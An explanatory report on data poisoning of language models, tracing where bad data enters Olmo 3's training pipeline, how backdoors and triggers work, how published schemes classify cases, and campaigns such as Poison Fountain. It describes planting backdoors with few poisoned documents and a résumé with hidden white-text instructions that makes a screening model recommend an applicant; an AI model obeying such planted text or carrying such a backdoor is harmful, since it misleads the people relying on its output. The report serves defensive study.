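# Data poisoning across the stages of building an AI model

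## Data poisoning and the stages of building a model

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's behaviour through its training data. In the narrow sense, an attacker plants the bad data. The broad sense also includes accidental errors, such as a bug in code that a programmer published without AI in mind.

The Register, a technology news site, named three sources of poisoned data in a January 2026 report on Poison Fountain, a campaign that, according to Futurism, urges website owners to feed flawed code to AI companies' crawlers. The sources are buggy code on public websites, factual misstatements on public websites, and manipulated datasets. In the Silent Branding attack, for example, researchers altered an image collection so that an image generator trained on it would insert a logo into its pictures. The sources differ in who controls the data and when it enters the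 model-building process. Owners of websites and code repositories control what appears on them, and developers collect billions of pages of this text for the early stages without reading it. Datasets have publishers, and developers often choose them by name for one of the later, much smaller stages, where a single example makes up a larger share of the data.

### How training turns text into behaviour

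A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. During training, a program feeds the model real text, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The penalty that training tries to reduce, for a passage of T tokens, is

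L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 0.001, the token adds 6.9 to the penalty; if it was 0.9, the token adds about 0.1. Truth and authorship appear nowhere in the formula. A false sentence shapes the weights in the same way as a true one, and a continuation that keeps turning up after the same sort of text becomes the model's own continuation.

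*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports an accidental example. The team tried adding sample conversations to a late stage of training, including the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. Those markers had not appeared in the model's earlier training. Afterwards the model produced the markers constantly, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When the team replaced the markers with ordinary text, the score was 46.02.

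Even a rare pattern can have such an effect. Suppose a company trains a gardening assistant on 200,000 pairs of questions and answers, and someone has slipped in 100 pairs in which the question mentions a violet wheelbarrow and the answer rhymes. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data *given the preceding text*. Rhyming answers make up 0.05% of all the answers, but 100% of the answers to questions about violet wheelbarrows, because the other 199,900 pairs never mention one. A false claim about a much-discussed subject is harder to teach the model, because it competes with every correct page about that subject.

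The rhyming wheelbarrow is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. The violet wheelbarrow is the trigger, and the rhyme the model produces in response is the payload. The poison count is 100 and the poison rate is 0.05%. To measure the attack success rate, a tester might ask the model 50 new questions that mention a violet wheelbarrow. If 45 of the answers rhyme, the rate is 90%. The tester should also ask about green wheelbarrows and roses to see how closely the rhyming is limited to the trigger. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor altogether because almost all of its questions are unrelated to the trigger.

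If the company doubled its training set with clean pairs, the poison rate would halve but the poison count would stay at 100. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two decides whether an attack works. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the rate fell more than twentyfold with little change in the result. This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example. In smaller follow-up runs, the team found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples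 that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, but leaves the question open.

The trigger does not have to appear in the training data either. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When a prompt set the year to that of the first film, in which the Terminator is the villain, the model adopted the villain's goals. It had learned both the trigger and the payload by generalising, so a search of the training examples for malicious content would have found little.

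Much poisoned data has no trigger. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) describes the backdoor as the most common form of targeted attack and distinguishes it from attacks meant to lower a model's general performance. Accidental bugs and false statements also lack a planted trigger, so the model may reproduce them whenever the subject comes up.

### From the crawl to the base model

Companies that release a model's weights usually keep its training data private. Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, so outsiders can follow its data from one stage to the next. Ai2 still uses this recipe, and its *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes five smaller models that went through the same three stages of pretraining, mid-training and long-context extension.

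The first stage is crawling, in which a program called a crawler visits web pages and saves copies. Ai2 took most of its text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, in 104 snapshots that end on 31 December 2024. The starting collection held 252.6 billion documents. Ai2's own crawler added 238 million PDFs, working outwards from academic sites and paper repositories. The code came from public GitHub repositories through an existing collection, Stack-Edu. At this stage, the owners of the pages, papers and repositories control the content, and nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of it.

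Text extraction then reduces each saved page to plain text. For web pages, a program stripped out the HTML. For PDFs, Ai2 used a transcription model, olmOCR, with a simpler tool as a fallback. It threw out any document that needed the fallback on more than one page in 250. These programs can accidentally introduce errors that no author wrote, and those errors carry over into the training text.

Filtering is automatic as well. Ai2's programs dropped pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. This removed 84.6% of the web documents and left 38.8 billion. Deduplication followed in three passes:

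- Removing exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents.
- Removing near-copies, with the most recent version kept, cut it to 9.8 billion.
- Removing passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents took out another 14% of the text and left 9.7 billion documents.

A false page that a hundred sites have copied word for word therefore counts about once, but pages that make the same claim in different words all remain.

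Ai2 then deliberately reintroduced some repetition. A small classifier scored every web page for quality, and Ai2 repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and discarded the lowest-scoring ones. In an illustrative curve from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. The classifier was trained on chat logs, instruction data and a collection of plain-language explanations as examples of quality. It measures resemblance to such text, so a well-written falsehood can score highly, and none of the other filters on web text tested whether a statement was true either. For the PDFs, human annotators worked out which kinds of document were too private to use, and language models applied the resulting rules.

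The result was a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, from which Ai2 drew a pretraining corpus of 5.93 trillion. The corpus was 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% GitHub code and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The code pool held only 137 billion tokens and the final corpus contained 409 billion, so the average piece of code, including any bugs, appeared about three times. To choose the proportions, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored each on benchmarks (standard tests), and fitted a statistical model to predict the best mixture. This raised the share of pages on science and software. The benchmark scores provide some check on the data, but only on whole categories, because a few hundred bad documents in a category of millions would hardly change them.

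Pretraining on this corpus used most of the model's computing power. Mid-training, the next stage, used 100 billion tokens of more selective material. Just over a quarter was web text chosen for quality, and more than half was synthetic, meaning that other models had written or rewritten it. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, so a commenter's mistake could become the answer marked correct. A single document makes up about sixty times as large a share of the mid-training data as it would of the pretraining corpus. Timing may also matter. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

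At this stage, Ai2 tested datasets individually. It mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained briefly on the mixture, and compared the result with a model trained on web text alone. Promising datasets then went into full-length trial runs, which Ai2 carried out in five rounds. The team also searched the data for benchmark questions, since training on them inflates a model's scores. It found complete test or validation sets inside published collections, including Flan and Nemotron, two large sets of training questions and answers. Nothing suggests that anyone put them there to corrupt a model. But if complete test sets can go unnoticed in popular datasets until someone writes a program to look for them, a few hundred altered examples could too.

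The same search also showed that bad data does not always have the expected effect. All of GSM8K had leaked into the training material, but the model trained with the leak scored worse on GSM8K than the one trained without it. Ettinger and colleagues cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked questions were in a different format from those in the test.

The last stage of building the base model was long-context extension, which trains a model to handle long documents. This stage used another 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About two thirds of the tokens came from the mid-training mixture and the rest from long PDFs.

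### From the base model to the assistant

A base model continues text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, using far less data than pretraining, and most of that data has a named source.

Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) trains the model on example requests with good answers. Ai2 used about 2.3 million examples for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step. The requests came largely from public datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Other companies' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers, so the developers of those models indirectly influenced the data. Programs tested the code and checked whether answers followed the instructions, and filters removed examples with broken reasoning, unclear licences or heavy repetition. Staff judged the finished model by asking it a series of questions.

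In preference training, the model receives two answers to the same request and learns to favour one. Many developers pay people to choose the better answer. For the 200,000 requests it used to train its reasoning model, Ai2 instead preferred the answer from a model with 32 billion weights and rejected the answer from a model with 0.6 billion. It filtered only the preferred answers, on the theory that a bad answer makes for a useful contrast. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so an adversary could poison the data by becoming one. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with web pages.

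In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers and learns from a score. Ai2's dataset held about 105,000 prompts. A program compared mathematical answers with a reference solution, test cases scored the code, and another language model graded general conversation on a scale from 0 to 1. Bad data can therefore be in a prompt, a reference solution, a test case or the behaviour of the grading model. Models had written many of the test cases, so Ai2 kept a coding problem only if its sample solution passed more than 80% of them, then deleted the tests that the solution failed. If the solution was wrong, this could delete a correct test. Ai2 found one accidental distortion by simple counting. The fictional character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in a draft set of 57,819 conversations, and Ai2 capped every character at ten.

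A customer may carry out the last stage by fine-tuning a finished model on company documents or support tickets. The customer can either download the weights or use the developer's online service. The customer supplies the data, decides how much of it to use, and may be the only one who ever looks at it. Souly and colleagues ran some of their poisoning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service.

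### Retrieval leaves the weights alone

A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood that was not in its training data. Many assistants search the web while they answer. In this step, called retrieval, software fetches documents and places their text beside the user's question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so later answers no longer draw on a false document once it is gone from the search results, whereas a falsehood absorbed in training remains until further training weakens it.

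Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist ranked first, based on a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the claim. The post's title calls this poisoned training data, but the speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page from the web rather than learning the claim in training. By comparison, Olmo 3's main web snapshots ended in December 2024, its larger reasoning model took about 56 days to train, and Ai2 released it in late 2025.

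Researchers also differ in what they call poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists retrieval as a setting for poisoning, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning, so a count of published "poisoning attacks" may include some that never changed a model's weights. The same page can reach users through search this week and through a new model's training data next year. A simple first test of where a false answer comes from is to ask the question again in a new conversation, with web search off and no other documents supplied. If the false answer persists, it probably comes from the weights.

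## Classifying a case of poisoning

Suppose a tester has traced a false answer to a model's weights. Someone now has to decide whom to call, what to check and how far the damage might reach. Six questions describe the case well enough for that:

1. Where did the data enter the pipeline?
2. What access did that require?
3. Did anyone intend to affect a model?
4. What form does the bad data take: a false fact, faulty code, a wrong label, a demonstrated behaviour or a stated rule?
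5. What effect does it have: general damage, a targeted belief or a backdoor?
6. Can an inspector see the problem in a single example?

One example is the gardening assistant that answers in rhyme when a question mentions a violet wheelbarrow. The poisoned data entered through the fine-tuning set, which the attacker needed permission to edit, and the attacker meant to change the model. The form is a demonstrated behaviour and the effect is a backdoor. An inspector who read one rhyming answer would probably take it for whimsy. In a real case, some parts of the classification will be "unknown", most often the intent.

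### Entry and access

"Training data" is too coarse a description of where poisoned data entered. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) splits data handling into six stages: sourcing, preprocessing, versioning, annotation, synthetic data, and the records of where data came from. Annotation is a separate stage because people do the work, which exposes it to kinds of manipulation that an automated filter does not face. The records also need checking because an attacker can alter them to disguise poisoned data.

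An error may also arise in one place and enter the training data in another. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, a mistaken Reddit comment could become a multiple-choice question in mid-training. Both places belong in the record, because the developer can delete the question but only the commenter can correct the comment.

The access a case required shows how many people could have caused it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) mainly distinguishes pretraining from all later stages. Anyone can put text on the web, whereas attacks on later stages assume an attacker who can change something that ordinary web users cannot access. But strangers also wrote part of Ai2's post-training data, which includes requests taken from the WildChat conversations.

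*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) questions whether attackers have the access that researchers assume. Its table of published attacks shows that most rely on the attacker being able to insert or alter some of the data, usually without good evidence that a real attacker could. Developers filter crawled text heavily and supervise the people who annotate it. Customers who fine-tune a model usually collect their own small datasets, and companies restrict access to their internal documents. The objection is now somewhat weaker, at least for pretraining, because *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker can use public discussion interfaces to add text to other people's pages.

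In a real incident, the answer should be specific enough to produce a list of names, such as everyone who could edit the repository or every contractor who rated a given batch. Some published schemes also classify attacks by how much the attacker knew about the model. That is not one of the six questions here because investigators can rarely establish it afterwards.

### Form, effect and visibility

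The form of the poisoned data determines which checks might catch it. An inspector can look up a false fact, run faulty code, or show a wrongly labelled example to a second person. A demonstrated behaviour is harder to catch, because an example of the assistant doing what the attacker wants may contain nothing false. A stated rule describes the behaviour without showing it, as in an article reporting that gardening assistants always rhyme about violet wheelbarrows.

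None of these forms covers removing data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that almost all published attacks insert or replace text, and calls deletion understudied. After a deletion, an inspector who read the remaining examples one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

The three effects correspond to categories in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025). NIST calls general damage "availability poisoning". In an early example, researchers wrote spam full of words from legitimate email, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate email too. This kind of damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a small number of chosen inputs, and NIST calls it "notoriously challenging to defend against". NIST also uses the term "backdoor".

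With language models, targeted poisoning and backdoors are hard to separate. One of NIST's examples of targeted poisoning is a model that answers incorrectly whenever a query contains a particular trigger word, which also fits NIST's definition of a backdoor. A practical rule is to check whether the wrong answer is about its trigger. For example, if a model praises a company's products whenever a user asks about that company, the effect is a targeted belief, but if the trigger is any mention of a violet wheelbarrow, the effect is a backdoor. A tester might well think to ask about the company but would have no reason to ask about the wheelbarrow.

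The usual terms don't reliably indicate whether an inspector could see the poison. Writers use "clean-label" in two ways. NIST uses it for attacks in which the attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. The systematic review uses it for poisoning in which a human judge would find every altered example correctly labelled. Suppose someone submits a malicious file to a service that labels files with antivirus software, and the software wrongly labels the file as safe. This case is clean-label in NIST's sense, because the attacker did not choose the label, but not in the review's sense, because the label is wrong. The review also found that some authors use "stealthy" for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that makes up a small share of the data.

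It is clearer to write down what an inspector would need in order to notice the problem. Sometimes the example alone is enough, but the inspector may also have to run a program, look something up or get a second opinion. The rhyming answers become suspicious only when someone compares many of them.

### What the published schemes are good for

NIST's taxonomy is the best source of shared names. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of development or use, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. One of its purposes is to standardise terms across groups, so a team writing to outside security specialists should use NIST's names for effects. The taxonomy is less useful for finding the faulty step because it treats training data as one category, whereas *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model* has six stages.

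OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is closer to a checklist. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. The entry advises them to record where data came from, vet data vendors, version datasets to track changes, and watch the training loss for anomalies. Its categories are loose, and its risks include users typing in confidential information that might later appear in the model's output, which is a privacy problem and need not corrupt the model's behaviour. It also calls poisoning an attack on integrity (the correctness of a model's output), while NIST lists some poisoning as an attack on availability (whether people can use the model at all).

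Citations of OWASP's list need a year because its entries change between editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a new edition came out on August 4, 2026. According to the security company Invicti, the new edition moves data and model poisoning from fourth place to fifth and expands the entry to include the subversion of fine-tuning.

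The systematic review is most useful for comparing experiments. Six of its 34 traits are measures of an attack: success rate, performance on clean inputs, efficiency, persistence, clean labels and stealth. The rest cover the attacker's choices: which examples to alter, what trigger to use, what behaviour to plant, and whether to give the victim poisoned data or a finished poisoned model. The review also separates fixed triggers, such as an inserted word, from triggers defined by a concept or a style of sentence. Its traits can distinguish two papers that both report a 90% success rate when one attacker only supplied data and the other controlled the whole training run. They are less suited to an incident of unknown origin, because using them means assuming that an attacker made choices.

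A lifecycle survey is a better guide to which team must fix a problem. He et al. divide the life of a model into six stages, from pretraining to retrieval, and list the data used in each. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use eight stages and give typical weaknesses and defences for each. For poisoned preference data, for example, they suggest auditing the dataset and re-running safety tests after training. For poisoned documents in a retrieval system, they suggest approved lists of sources and labels showing each document's origin. They argue that the word "poisoning" is not enough by itself because it could refer to pretraining data, a document store, an agent's memory or even a monitoring log.

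*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) covers images, audio and graphs as well as text. It sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal, whether the attacker changes labels, what the attacker knows, and how the training is organised. The last criterion matters when many participants train a model together, because one of them can send in corrupted updates without touching anyone else's data.

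### A case that two schemes file differently

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a separate entry on the same list, describes an unqualified job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé as white text on a white background. The employer's screening system adds the résumé to a searchable collection. When a recruiter asks about the applicant, the system retrieves the résumé, and the model follows the hidden instructions and recommends the applicant.

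OWASP labels this scenario "Data Poisoning", but NIST would classify it as indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read while in use. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker can access, and the applicant controlled a document that the model read in use but had no control over the model's training data. For the same reason, NIST classifies attacks that researchers call "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection.

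NIST's placement fits the definition of data poisoning used here, because the model's weights never changed. It also leads more directly to the remedy, which is to delete the résumé and scan new ones for hidden text, with no retraining. But if the employer later fine-tunes a model on its stored résumés and the accompanying recommendations, the same file becomes poisoned training data, and deleting it no longer undoes the effect.

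### Does poisoning need a poisoner?

Security writers mostly reserve the word "poisoning" for the work of an adversary. NIST defines poisoning attacks as adversarial attacks during training and excludes design flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy without an adversary. The systematic review also counts only adversarial attacks.

The best argument for the narrow usage is that attackers adapt to defences, which accidental errors can't do. If a filter catches 95% of a common type of bug this year, it will probably catch about the same share next year. An attacker who learns how the filter works will write code that falls in the other 5%. NIST's real-world cases show people adapting in this way. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after Twitter users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that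 later malicious messages would get through. Both systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers exploited that. The broad usage also risks making the word meaningless, because every large collection of web text contains false statements and every language model would therefore count as poisoned.

One argument for the broad usage is that the training formula is the same for a careless bug and a malicious one. Someone inspecting the data may not be able to tell them apart either. NIST cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Accidental damage can also be as serious as deliberate damage. Wang and Luan describe findings that fine-tuning on unusual but non-toxic examples can weaken a model's safety training about as much as an adversary's data can. OWASP itself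 uses the broad sense in its entry on embeddings, where it says that data poisoning can be unintentional.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang keep both ideas by defining a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and an attack as an intentional act. A pipeline that trains on unreviewed code therefore has the same vulnerability whether the next bug in that code is accidental or planted deliberately.

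Poisoning can also be deliberate without being malicious. Although He and colleagues define poisoning as the use of maliciously designed data, they also propose "trust-centric" poisoning, in which developers use the same techniques for good ends. A developer might plant a hidden trigger in its own model to prove ownership if someone copies it, or add corrective examples to reduce a bias. Such a case may be a backdoor even though nobody is attacking the model.

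Someone checking a pipeline should start with the broad sense of poisoning, because the same gap lets in both accidents and attacks, and the cause is often unknown when the investigation begins. Accidents and attacks still need separate labels in the record because they call for different checks. Suppose the gardening company reads a random 1,000 of its 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. If 2% of the pairs contain honest mistakes, the sample will include about 20 of them. If an attacker planted 100 pairs, the chance that the sample includes any of them is only about 39%. Reading a random sample is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the rate of common accidents, but it can't reliably rule out an attack.

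The response also depends on whether the bug was planted. A developer can remove an accidental bug and look for others like it, but after finding a planted one has to suspect everything else from the same source, including data that passed inspection.

### Five cases

The table applies the six questions to five short cases. "Intended" means intended to affect a model.

| Case | Entry point | Access required | Intended? | Form | Effect | Visible in one example? |
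|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental bug in a popular repository | Code in the pretraining corpus | Permission to change the repository | No (accidental) | Faulty code | Narrow error: the model repeats the bug in similar code | Often, if a programmer reads or runs the code |
| Propaganda site | Web text in the pretraining corpus | A website | Depends on the intended audience | False fact | Targeted belief | Yes, if someone checks the claim |
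| Altered image dataset that teaches a generator to add a logo | Curated training set | Ability to publish or edit the dataset | Yes | Demonstrated behaviour | Targeted: the logo appears in generated pictures | Rarely; one logo looks ordinary |
| Dishonest rater | Preference data | A job or contract as a rater | Depends on the rater's motive | Wrong label | General damage, a targeted belief or a backdoor | Sometimes; honest raters also disagree |
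| Owner who poisons their own published work | Images collected from the web | Control of one's own work | Yes | Altered image with a true caption; closest to a wrong label | General damage to training on that work | Often not |

The repository bug does not fit neatly into any of the three effects. It is too narrow to count as general damage, and nobody chose a target. The standard categories describe what an attacker wants, so for an accident it is better to write down what the model gets wrong.

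Whether a propaganda site counts as deliberate poisoning depends on whom its operators meant to reach, which might not be clear from the pages themselves. If they wrote only for human readers, the false statements count as accidental errors once a crawler collects them, even though the operators lied on purpose. If they also wrote for crawlers, as some researchers suspect of the pro-Russian Pravda network, the poisoning is deliberate.

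A dishonest rater is not necessarily poisoning the data. One who clicks at random to finish sooner is cheating the employer but isn't trying to change the model, and will probably cause only accidental, general damage. Another who consistently rewards answers containing a certain phrase is poisoning the preference data. A single rating from either could pass for an honest difference of opinion, so the developer has to compare many ratings from the same person.

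The published schemes also differ on how to classify the owner's case. Wang and Luan list "unlearnable examples", files that owners alter so that unauthorised training on them fails, among the defences that protect data. Under NIST's definitions, the same files could count as a clean-label availability attack. The developer may be able to remedy this case more simply than the other four, by leaving out work whose owner has not agreed to its use.

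## Buggy and insecure public code

Most faults in public code are accidental. For example, a programmer may forget to check an input, the program works anyway, and someone later copies the file from GitHub into a pretraining corpus. Since the start of 2026, a small campaign has also been offering website owners deliberately faulty code. Researchers have also shown how an attacker could make a coding assistant write insecure code for some users and secure code for everyone else.

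### Why models repeat common bugs

A web shop may need to look up customers by name. The safe way is to send the name to the database separately from the command. The quick way is to paste the name into the command, which lets a visitor make the database run code by typing it in place of a name. This weakness is called SQL injection. Both versions work as long as customers type ordinary names, so both are common in public code. If 30% of the lookups in the training data use the quick way, the model learns to give that version a probability of about 30%. The probability is likely to be higher if the file the model is completing already contains pasted-together commands, because programmers tend to repeat their habits within a file.

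Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes two early measurements of how often models write such faults. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, tasks drawn from a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. About 40% of the resulting programs contained exploitable vulnerabilities. A later, larger study examined some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, using formal analysis (mathematical reasoning about what a program can do), and found at least 62% of them vulnerable. Neither figure is a rate for everyday code, because Pearce and colleagues chose tasks in which a dangerous mistake was possible, and C leaves many safety checks to the programmer, such as whether a list has room for another item.

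*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures from a baseline test for an attack on coding models. The researchers took Python scripts that had passed CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, removed one function from each, and asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write the missing function. They tested for five weaknesses, one at a time. On 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, at most 0.3% of the completed scripts had the weakness in question. The share ranged from 0% to 5.2% on scripts that did riskier jobs, such as opening files or querying databases, and from 1.6% to 29.3% on synthetic scripts written around the weaknesses. The gap between these figures and the 62% for C doesn't show how much models have improved, because the C study counted any vulnerability in a whole program.

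Ghanem attributes the faults to the training data, noting that the nine models in the C study differed little and made broadly the same errors. This evidence is indirect, since some tasks may be hard for every model. For a more direct test, Tran and colleagues scanned 6 million scripts from The Stack, a large collection of public code, and fine-tuned a model on those in which CodeQL found a weakness. As far as anyone knows, these were ordinary accidental bugs. After training, the share of the model's code with improper input validation (a failure to check what a user sends) rose from 3.4% to 38.2%. Path traversal, which lets an outsider reach files elsewhere on the server, rose from 3.5% to 14.2%. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. The team found too few examples of a fourth weakness to test it. Training concentrated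 on ordinary bugs can therefore make a model's code less secure, but the size of the effect varies greatly between weaknesses. Tran and colleagues suspect that the scripts were too varied in purpose for the model to learn some of the weaknesses well.

Programmers don't reliably correct these faults. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

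### Backdoors that nobody planted

Accidental patterns in code can also make a model behave as if it had a backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this a natural backdoor. This report treats it as an accidental error.

The team took models trained on ordinary data and searched for variable names that would push the output towards a chosen answer. For a model that labels code as defective or sound, the search looks for a name t that minimises the average of

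L(f(x ⊕ t), y)

over a small sample of clean code x. Here x ⊕ t is the code with the name inserted, f is the model, y is the answer the searcher wants, and L is the usual training penalty. A low value means that the name makes the model give that answer for many different pieces of code.

The names found this way changed the predictions of one small code model, UniXcoder, in 68% of cases on average, but those of another, CodeT5, in only about 6%. The team also tried to make models replace a word in a code summary with its opposite, such as "open" with "close". This worked in 5.4% of cases for a small version of StarCoder and 7.1% for a small version of DeepSeek-Coder. Backdoors that the researchers planted for comparison succeeded almost every time on the defect task. Even a weak effect can matter. In one code search for a way to read credentials from a file, changing a single variable to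 a very common name moved an insecure result, with a secret key written into the code, from sixth place to second.

Lopsided training data seems to be one cause. Each name Chen and colleagues examined contained at least one word that appeared unusually often alongside the target answer in the training set. Removing that word weakened the effect much more than removing other parts of the name. Yet the words most strongly associated with the target answer did little better than random ones without the rest of the name, so the combination matters too. Changing training settings, such as the learning rate, made little difference. Names found on one model often worked on another fine-tuned on the same dataset, though usually less well.

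It is unclear how often programmers would set off a natural backdoor by chance. Some of the names are odd combinations that few people would write, and the team checked only whether their parts occur in real code. Most of the models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. Still, a trigger-like reaction to a variable name does not prove that someone poisoned the data, which matters to anyone investigating a suspected attack. Screening the training data for poisoned examples gave inconsistent results, as one might expect when there are none to remove. Retraining the model to ignore a name worked better, cutting UniXcoder's rate from 68.1% to 1.2%, but it requires finding the name first.

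### Poison Fountain and the case against it

Website owners who join the Poison Fountain campaign embed links in their pages for crawlers to follow, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The links lead to a central service that writes new text and code for every request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that most of the text is written like technical documentation, with invented facts or muddled reasoning. The code comes in many programming languages and usually looks normal. One sample wrote a blank when it had a value to save and tried to save the value when there was none. The developer can change what every participating site serves by updating the central service, and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

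The organisers are anonymous. Red Hot Cyber, relaying a report in The Register, says that there are five of them and that some work for major American AI companies, but this rests on the word of someone inside the project. On the project's website, the organisers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species and, as Futurism reports, say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider told The Register that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

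Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to the research that found 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. That result has little bearing on Poison Fountain, because the 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that each fault they had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once in 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain. Training on them would expose a model to many unrelated mistakes, each competing with correct code on the same subject. Enough of these mistakes might still make the model worse in general, but nobody has measured how many it would take.

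The campaign also seems to have a small following. Zhang and colleagues searched 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 posts about practical action against AI, of which 151 concerned data poisoning. The developer had written more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to Poison Fountain.

The usual objection is that poisoning hurts the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, warns of collateral damage, since chatbots already repeat nonsense with confidence and corrupted training data would make that worse. If the campaign succeeded, it would first hurt people who use the models, such as a student who copies a wrong answer or a clinic whose booking software has an inverted check. Large companies can pay for extra screening, while a university group that trains an open model may have little beyond the public filters.

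Someone who shares the organisers' fear of machine intelligence could justify those harms only if the damage slows AI development. Poison that the leading companies filter out, and that weakens only smaller groups' models, would do harm without serving the campaign's purpose.

### What corpus filters let through

Reddit users disagree about whether the output of these tools would get past developers' training data filters. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine. A tarpit wastes a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. In one trial, a crawl of an ordinary test site finished after 395 requests, while a crawl of an Iocaine maze still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests.

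The tarpit Nepenthes generates its pages with a Markov chain, a program that records which words follow which in a source text and strings words together accordingly. Short phrases sound natural, but the passage as a whole means nothing. Iocaine's pages contain titles, links and descriptive data, but no article. A site owner might install a tarpit only to keep crawlers busy, so any effect on a model may be accidental.

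The researchers collected the material in three ways:

- They requested 2,000 documents from the live Poison Fountain service in August 2026. Of these, 1,003 went to the code filters and 968 to the text filters, and the team set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable.
- They produced 4,000 Nepenthes pages offline with the tool's original generator, half from a model trained on old books and half from one trained on web text.
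- They ran Iocaine on their own machine and sampled 2,000 of its pages.

Three team members checked 322 of the Poison Fountain documents by hand for functions that do not exist, misuse of real ones, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. The most common defects in the code documents were misuse of a real function (57.9%) and broken logic (56.7%). They found no defects in about a third of the supposedly poisoned documents.

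For code, the team rebuilt the filters used for StarCoder2, a family of open coding models. These filters remove near-copies, automatically generated files, files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, and markup. They would have kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of a sample of ordinary GitHub files. Of the hand-checked code that survived, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

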